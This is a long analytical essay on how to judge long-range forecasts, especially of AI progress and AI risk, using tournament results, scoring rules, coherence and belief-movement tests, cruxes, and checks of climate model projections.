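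If forecaster $i$ gives a distant event the probability $p_i$, the combined forecast is $\sum w_i p_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and depend on near-term scores. Suppose one forecaster gives 40% and another 2%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 21%. If the first forecaster has the better near-term record and gets three times the weight of the second, it rises to 30.5%.

Giving more weight to forecasters with better near-term scores helps only if those scores reflect skill more than luck and the skill carries over to longer periods and other kinds of events. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters also have to disagree about the distant event, because otherwise the weights make no difference.

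There is good evidence that forecasting skill is real over short periods. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a US government tournament on geopolitics, and as a group they stayed accurate for several years. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But the year 2100 is about ninety times as far away as 300 days.

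The evidence that skill carries over is mixed. In Tetlock's long-range study, accuracy fell more slowly on subjects where expertise had helped with the shorter forecasts, which suggests some link within a subject. But skill may not transfer between kinds of question. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test about a year earlier, the AI systems of that time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

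### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to look for a link between near-term accuracy and long-range views. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the rest were mostly experts in these fields. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate.

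Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
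| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Judged on these four questions alone, the AI experts would deserve more weight.

On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

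One explanation for both results is that experts expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did. The faster forecasts were closer to the truth in AI but further from it in climate technology. If so, the experts' better scores on AI may reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

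The participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than two rules that require no expertise, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

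Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This was several times the gap between superforecasters and experts, so combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups would have. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

The institute then compared each person's near-term accuracy with their estimates of risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore change the group's long-range forecast very little.

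Despite this result, accurate forecasters may still be better at long range. The institute correlated accuracy with beliefs, and nobody will know for decades whose beliefs were right. If the accurate participants' estimates clustered tightly around the truth while the others' scattered evenly on both sides of it, the correlation would still be zero. To look for this pattern, researchers could check whether the accurate participants agreed more closely with one another.

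### Which way short-range AI forecasts have erred

Other short-range records suggest that whether people underestimate or overestimate AI progress depends on the year and on what they are forecasting, so evaluators probably can't correct the error by shifting every forecast toward faster progress.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI tests at the end of June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each test. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that forecasters expected a first-year score of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Forecasters also underestimated progress on recognizing actions in videos, but overestimated progress on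 a test of whether image recognition resists deliberate attempts to fool it.

The 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved, so the forecasters would have looked much better if it had been announced slightly later. But the timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

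The results were different in the second year, by which time Steinhardt had also made forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Steinhardt slightly overestimated the MATH result, which fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast, and slightly underestimated the MMLU result, which fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. Steinhardt also ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters, but the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so a newer Metaculus forecast had to stand in for the outcome. Some of the experts may also have known about the 50.3% result when they made their first forecasts.

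Steinhardt's opinion of experts changed that year. In 2022, Steinhardt thought AI researchers had probably underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. That impression came from informal conversations, whereas experts in the tournament wrote down numbers and had some incentive to get them right. An expert's casual remarks may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate the same expert would be in a tournament.

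For 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes material explaining AI, surveyed 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
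| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

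The forecasts for the tests were fairly good, with errors in both directions. Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome about 77% of the time on average across the seven questions in the table, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

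The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record and tends to err in the other direction. It graded 69 of its yearly predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48% right, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Many of the misses came from expecting something too early. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. By 2022, chips were at the centre of US export controls.

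The report's writers grade themselves and don't attach probabilities to their predictions, so this record can't show how well calibrated they are. They also choose the questions, and say they prefer unusual events to safe predictions. Counting partial hits as half, an analysis of the first 59 predictions gave them 75% on what AI companies would do and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions apiece.

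These records don't support applying the same correction to every forecast. Someone who reacted to the 2022 results by raising every forecast of an AI test score would have done worse on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Concluding that AI's effects always lag behind its test scores would have led a forecaster to miss the growth in revenue.

### One question about a Millennium Prize Problem

Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Thirteen years later, a panel of experts gave probabilities for a closely related question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that asks 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, new questions every month.

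The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's AI model, Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that, a week before the release, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. OpenAI had solved another Millennium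 Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September.

The panel's question has not yet formally resolved. A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without such reports by the deadline, the answer is "no". In December 2026 the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

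If the answer for 2040 turns out to be "yes", which now seems very likely, the experts' scores will be:

| Position among experts | Probability for 2040 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 25th percentile | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Median | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 75th percentile | 81% | 0.036 | 0.21 |
| 90th percentile | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The gap between Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.036 comes from one event, so it can't settle which expert to trust. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will score 0.49 on about three in ten of the events they give a 30% chance. The expert who gave 81% considered this event 2.7 times as likely as the expert who gave 30% did. An evaluator who had trusted the two equally should now put about 73% on the first expert having the better view of this question, and much less on that expert being better at forecasting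 AI in general.

The 2027 deadline shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's revised *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the institute will consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains these conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Because of them, he gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 80% for 2040.

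On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will resolve "no" even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the deadline, and his Brier score will be 0.0004. But the question depends on reports that a solution has been found, and the Clay Institute could confirm that before considering any prize. Mayland's score would then be 0.96. If the question does resolve "no", people who had thought the mathematics was beyond AI will also score well, and their scores won't distinguish them from people who had read the rules.

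The experts' reasons are more informative than their scores. Some experts with low forecasts argued that current AI can't do creative mathematics, and the proofs of 2026 count heavily against that view. Others pointed to the two-year rule, which the proofs don't affect. Many with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by the chief executive of Google DeepMind that the company might be a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and almost right about the date, but a different company solved it first.

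An expert who gave a 95% probability because computers can check proofs had a good reason, but that reason doesn't apply to most jobs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Has anyone really tested the link?

People who want to weight forecasters by accuracy can make a good case that the tournament was too weak a test to find a link. Sarma and colleagues likewise list the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of AGI forecasting in general.

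Thirty-eight questions aren't many when most of them do little to distinguish the participants. If two forecasters disagree on every question as widely as the experts who gave 30% and 81%, and one of them is right about the probabilities, about eight independent questions would typically make the outcomes 100 times as likely under that forecaster's probabilities as under the other's. If they give 5% and 10% instead, reaching the same ratio takes more than 200 questions. Many of the tournament's questions were about similarly unlikely events.

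Luck in the scores also makes any real correlation look smaller. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would show up as 0.15. With 169 people, a measured correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so the tournament could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Correlated outcomes provide less evidence about whom to trust than the same number of independent outcomes would. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI outcomes gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 65 to 1. This would be strong evidence for the experts if the outcomes were independent. But better language models contributed to all four, and a superforecaster who had learned of the surprising MATH score would surely have raised the 2.3% probability for the Olympiad.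 If the four outcomes were a single event, the ratio would be only between 2 and 4.

The participants were also all highly skilled, which makes it hard to see what difference skill makes. Murphy and colleagues have some evidence from a wider range of people. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast inaccurately, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. This result is harder to attribute to participants having similar skill, but it also relates accuracy only to people's beliefs, not to the accuracy of their long-range forecasts.

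The AI Digest survey shows a similar result when respondents are grouped by when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 had a mean forecasting score of −0.014 across the five tests, and those who expected it later had 0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny compared with the range of leaderboard scores, about −6 to 2, and is not statistically significant. The early group predicted higher results on the tests, but the outcomes fell on both sides of the median forecast, so predicting higher or lower results gave neither group much advantage.

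More fundamentally, test scores may not separate these groups because, as Epoch AI points out, people can expect the same results on a test and disagree about what they mean. One person may think that an AI with a high score on RE-Bench could soon automate AI research. Another may think that the tasks are too tidy to resemble real research, and expect HLMI decades later. Questions about the disagreements behind their forecasts would separate them better.

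For now, a good near-term record is a reason to take someone's short-range forecasts seriously, and a very bad record is a reason to doubt their longer-range ones too. Nobody has shown that, among people with decent records, giving extra weight to the most accurate improves forecasts for 2100.

### What the 2030 resolutions could add

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then rank participants by their scores on the questions that resolved by 2025 and check whether those at the top also did better on forecasts made eight years ahead. To keep optimism about technology from determining the result, it should rank participants separately for AI and for climate technology, and check whether the ranking in one subject predicts success in the other.

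Some questions will be more useful than others for deciding which group to trust. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did, but the result will depend on one man's judgment. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability the experts did, which is almost no evidence for trusting them more. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so that question won't help us choose between them.

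Questions about the number of people in work and software's share of the American economy could be more informative, because people who agree about AI tests may still disagree about these effects. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can also help, since it asks the same people about several dates and has begun to repeat questions. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute collected the panel's first updates, on AI's impact on society by 2040. Researchers can now start to check whether people with good near-term scores also change their long-range forecasts sooner and in the direction that later evidence supports.

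If skill turns out to last for eight years, that would be a good reason to give accurate forecasters more weight on questions about the 2030s. But forecasts for 2100 would still cover a period almost ten times as long as the one tested.

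## Can a forecast be scored before its outcome is known?

Most people now forecasting events in 2100 won't live to see the results. Researchers have developed several ways to judge such forecasts in the meantime. They can pay forecasters to predict what other skilled forecasters will say, check whether one person's probabilities are consistent with each other, test whether someone's forecasts change too much over time, and look for near-term questions whose answers would change the minds of people who disagree.

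### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can resolve:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have resolved.
2. Divide them into two teams that don't communicate.
3. Ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median answer.
4. Pay forecasters more the closer they come to that median, measured by the squared difference.

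If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. But they could also all settle on a worse answer. Suppose three people win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer is the only stable one if they all know that at least one of them always works hard, and all expect careful work to lead to the same number.

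The method also assumes that forecasters trust the other team's judgment. In the paper's model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight $\alpha$ and about the prize with weight $\pi$, and the best answer is

$$f = \frac{\alpha \cdot (\text{own belief}) + \pi \cdot (\text{expected answer of the others})}{\alpha + \pi}$$

A forecaster who expects the other team to be right reports their own belief. But suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 20%, expects the other team to say 5%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best answer is (20 + 3 × 5)/4, or about 9%, which hides most of their disagreement with the other team.

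Karger and colleagues reply that nobody has much reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. That seems reasonable for questions like those the records are based on, but less convincing for extinction caused by AI, where everyone knows that skilled people disagree.

Forecasters may also ignore information that they think the other team lacks. Large teams that share what they find reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Organizers can discourage laziness and collusion by having judges grade the forecasters' reasoning and by keeping the teams anonymous.

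In the first experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win them only by lottery. On a standardized error scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers scored whole distributions instead of central estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

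Rewarding agreement with experts can make people try about as hard as rewarding accuracy does. But the experiment's questions resolved within weeks. The superforecasters on the panel were also more accurate than the other groups, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

In the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

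Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error like this, because each team did well by matching the other's low numbers. The teams also drew on published models and news stories available to both, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Their ranking of policies could still have been good even though their totals were too low. Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. The teams ranked stay-at-home orders as the best single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for them. However, the orders in those studies were often less strict.

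The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is a weak reason to lower one's own estimates, because people with typical views may find it easier to guess what typical participants will say, and because the tournament's experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress.

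### Do the probabilities fit together?

A coherence test compares one person's answers to linked questions. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045. Asked about the chance of AGI by 2045 if it hasn't arrived by 2035, the same forecaster says 25%. The rules of probability require

$$P(\text{by 2045}) = P(\text{by 2035}) + P(\text{not by 2035}) \times P(\text{by 2045} \mid \text{not by 2035})$$

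The right side is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, so the answers are ten percentage points apart. If the forecaster were willing to bet at these odds, someone could take ten cents from them whatever happened. The forecaster would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives by 2045, and would sell, for 40 cents, a combination of bets on the other two answers that pays a dollar in exactly the same circumstances.

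The test doesn't show which answer is wrong. To make the answers consistent, the forecaster could lower the chance by 2045 to 40%, raise the conditional chance to 37.5%, or raise the chance by 2035 to 33%. These changes have different implications for someone planning for the 2030s, so the evaluator should ask the forecaster which answer they trust least. Small inconsistencies may come from rounding.

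Coherence is also an easy test to pass. Answers of 1%, 2% and about 1% are coherent, and so are answers of 90%, 99% and 90%.

Evaluators should test individuals and not group medians, because a group of perfectly coherent people can have incoherent medians:

| Forecaster | By 2035 | By 2045, if not by 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 64% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 60% |
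| Median | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The first two medians imply 36% by 2045, but the median answer is 60%. Nobody in the group has made a mistake.

Asking the same question in two formats is another kind of coherence test. A commenter on the tournament announcement pointed out that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A difference that large makes both sets of answers weak evidence of what the public believes. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, but nobody in the discussion cited a test on them.

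### How much should a forecast move?

People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability $p$, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates rationally, by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

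$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

The reason is that rational forecasters can't expect their next forecast to be higher than the present one, or they would raise the present one now. For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals $(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$, which averages zero if the expected change in $p$ is zero.

For example, the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and total movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. These two cases are equally likely, so the average total movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

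Now take a forecaster whose probability goes from 50% to 70%, 40%, 60% and 30%:

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Total movement, and fall in uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The forecaster moved 6.5 times as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify on average. A rational person can still exceed the average after a run of conflicting news. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, total movement until the question resolves must average 0.25. Since movement can't be negative, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this 5% limit also holds for a lower threshold of about 2.07, and they suspect from simulations that the true threshold is near 1.31. Even if the event now happened, taking the forecast from 30% to 100%, this forecaster's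 total movement would be only 0.75, below all three thresholds.

The test therefore needs many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, or about a dozen paths like this one, each on a separate question. They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. The excess can be much larger outside forecasting tournaments. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that people's wage expectations in a national survey moved about five times as much as the fall in their uncertainty.

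Too much movement in a forecast suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they already knew, while too little suggests that they underreact or favour evidence for what they already believe. Overreaction and underreaction can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone could therefore pass the test despite overreacting to every AI product launch and underreacting to a real breakthrough.

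The test usually misses a wrong starting probability if the forecaster then updates sensibly. It also misses mistakes in revising a forecast of exactly 50%, because $2p_t-1$ is then zero.

### What do moving AGI dates show?

Forecast dates for AGI have moved a lot since 2020. AI researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In late 2025, Kokotajlo pushed a central estimate back by about three years, and in 2026 his group moved its dates earlier after evidence of faster progress. These revisions alone don't show that the forecasters are reacting to headlines.

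The movement test doesn't support that conclusion. It works for probabilities because they must stay between 0% and 100%, whereas a date has no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however volatile, could be typical of some rational forecaster, so we can't rule out a series without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. For an expected date, total squared movement should on average equal the initial variance by the time the event happens. If the forecaster's initial standard deviation was 15 years, the variance is 225, and a single 13-year shift accounts for 169 of it. If it was 40 years, the variance is 1,600, and the same shift accounts for about a tenth.

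The large shifts mainly show that forecasts of AGI dates should have had wide ranges. A forecaster who claimed in 2022 to know the date to within three years, and then moved it by 13 years, was almost certainly overconfident, but one who said AGI could arrive at any time this century may have updated perfectly well.

The published dates are also hard to test because most are medians, while the rule is about averages, and because surveys often ask different people each time. A date that slips isn't necessarily a sign of bias, either. If AGI has the same small chance of arriving every year, the median stays the same number of years away until AGI arrives, so the date moves one year later each year.

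It would be better to ask the same people repeatedly for the chance of AGI by a fixed year, such as 2040. Suppose someone has gone from 20% to 50% since 2020. Their movement is 0.09, and their uncertainty has also risen by 0.09. A single revision like this looks bad but is weak evidence against the forecaster, because someone who starts at 20% should expect a total movement of 0.16 before the question resolves. Adding a thousand people who made the same revision after the same news wouldn't help much, because they are all reacting to one event.

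### Which question would change their minds?

Two people can pass every one of these tests and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought such people together in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

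For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk outside the project. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

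The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. Unlike RAND's cruxes, these came with probabilities for the event, for catastrophe if it happens, and for catastrophe if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a fairly good crux, in which a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of the event at 20%. The skeptic's risk estimate would rise to 3.4% if the event happens and fall to 0.4% if it doesn't. These estimates are coherent, since 0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1. On average, learning the outcome would change the skeptic's estimate by just under one percentage point, which is large relative to 1% but small relative to a gap of 20 points.

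Rosenberg's team and the participants came up with about 250 questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%.

Simple arithmetic shows why the best crux narrowed the disagreement so little. Suppose both sides agree on how likely an event is, and the concerned person will stay more worried than the skeptic whether or not it happens. If their forecasts are coherent, the expected gap between them once the outcome is known equals the gap today. If one outcome would narrow the gap, the other must widen it. As long as the concerned person stays more worried either way, a crux can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is.

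For example, suppose a concerned person thinks a dangerous finding has an 80% chance of happening, and puts the risk at 28% if it happens and 13% if it doesn't. Their overall risk estimate is 25%. A skeptic gives the finding a 20% chance, with risks of 3% and 0.5%, for an overall estimate of 1%. The gap between them is 24 points today, and would be 25 points with the finding and 12.5 without it. If we take 50% as a compromise on how likely the finding is, the expected gap falls to about 19 points. But in the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments, which left few such cruxes to find.

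Much of the disagreement seems to be about the longer run. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle that difference.

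Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so the results may not apply to people with moderate views. Failing to converge isn't unusual, though. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, in which the usual result was a better understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. All 29 had completed their projects, so the sample excludes abandoned collaborations.

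The list of cruxes may also miss how people think, since two people can answer the same conditional questions while breaking the problem down quite differently. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters try putting their own probabilities into an opponent's breakdown to see what results.

### Conditional trees

The institute also looked for better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate substantially, typically one for each of several dates. For each event, they also estimated what the probability would be if it happened. The answers form a simple tree of linked forecasts.

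McCaslin and colleagues turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their minds. They did the same for the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

That is less impressive in absolute terms. On a scale where 100% means learning for certain whether AI causes extinction, the best platform question scored 0.28%. The best interview question for 2030 scored 3.55%. It was about whether AI systems would seriously damage people's rights, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The highest score was 6.34%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments responding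 poorly, and even an answer to that question would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users mostly choose questions because they find them interesting, not as clues about extinction. The eight raters were relatively skeptical about AI risk and made some of their estimates in a minute or less. Experts valued questions about whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions more than the superforecasters did, so a different panel might have ranked the questions differently.

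All these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. Researchers can begin to check this in 2030. If one of the warning signs appears, and skeptics who said they would triple their estimate in response don't change it, the question was much less informative than its score implied.

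## How can a forecasting model be tested part by part?

A forecasting model has inputs, such as how fast chips get cheaper, and a mechanism that turns them into a forecast. Either can be wrong while the other is right, and errors in both can cancel out. Evaluators therefore learn more by checking them separately, and they can often check the inputs years before the forecast comes due.

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted hardware progress well but was wrong about how it would lead to strong AI. As Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec estimated in 1988 that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow. Someone who had checked only the hardware forecast would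 have thought Moravec was on track.

### Seventeen climate projections

A climate projection combines physics with an assumed path for forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) used two tests to judge the physics separately in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 (*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*).

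They first compared projected with observed warming. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% range for the difference included zero. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing:

$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the increase in human-caused forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projects 0.3°C of warming from 0.6 units of forcing, and actual warming is 0.2°C from 0.4 units. The projected warming is 50% too high, but the response is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model's physics passes this test.

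On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent, including five that had failed the first test. Of the other three, one had passed the first test and two had failed it.

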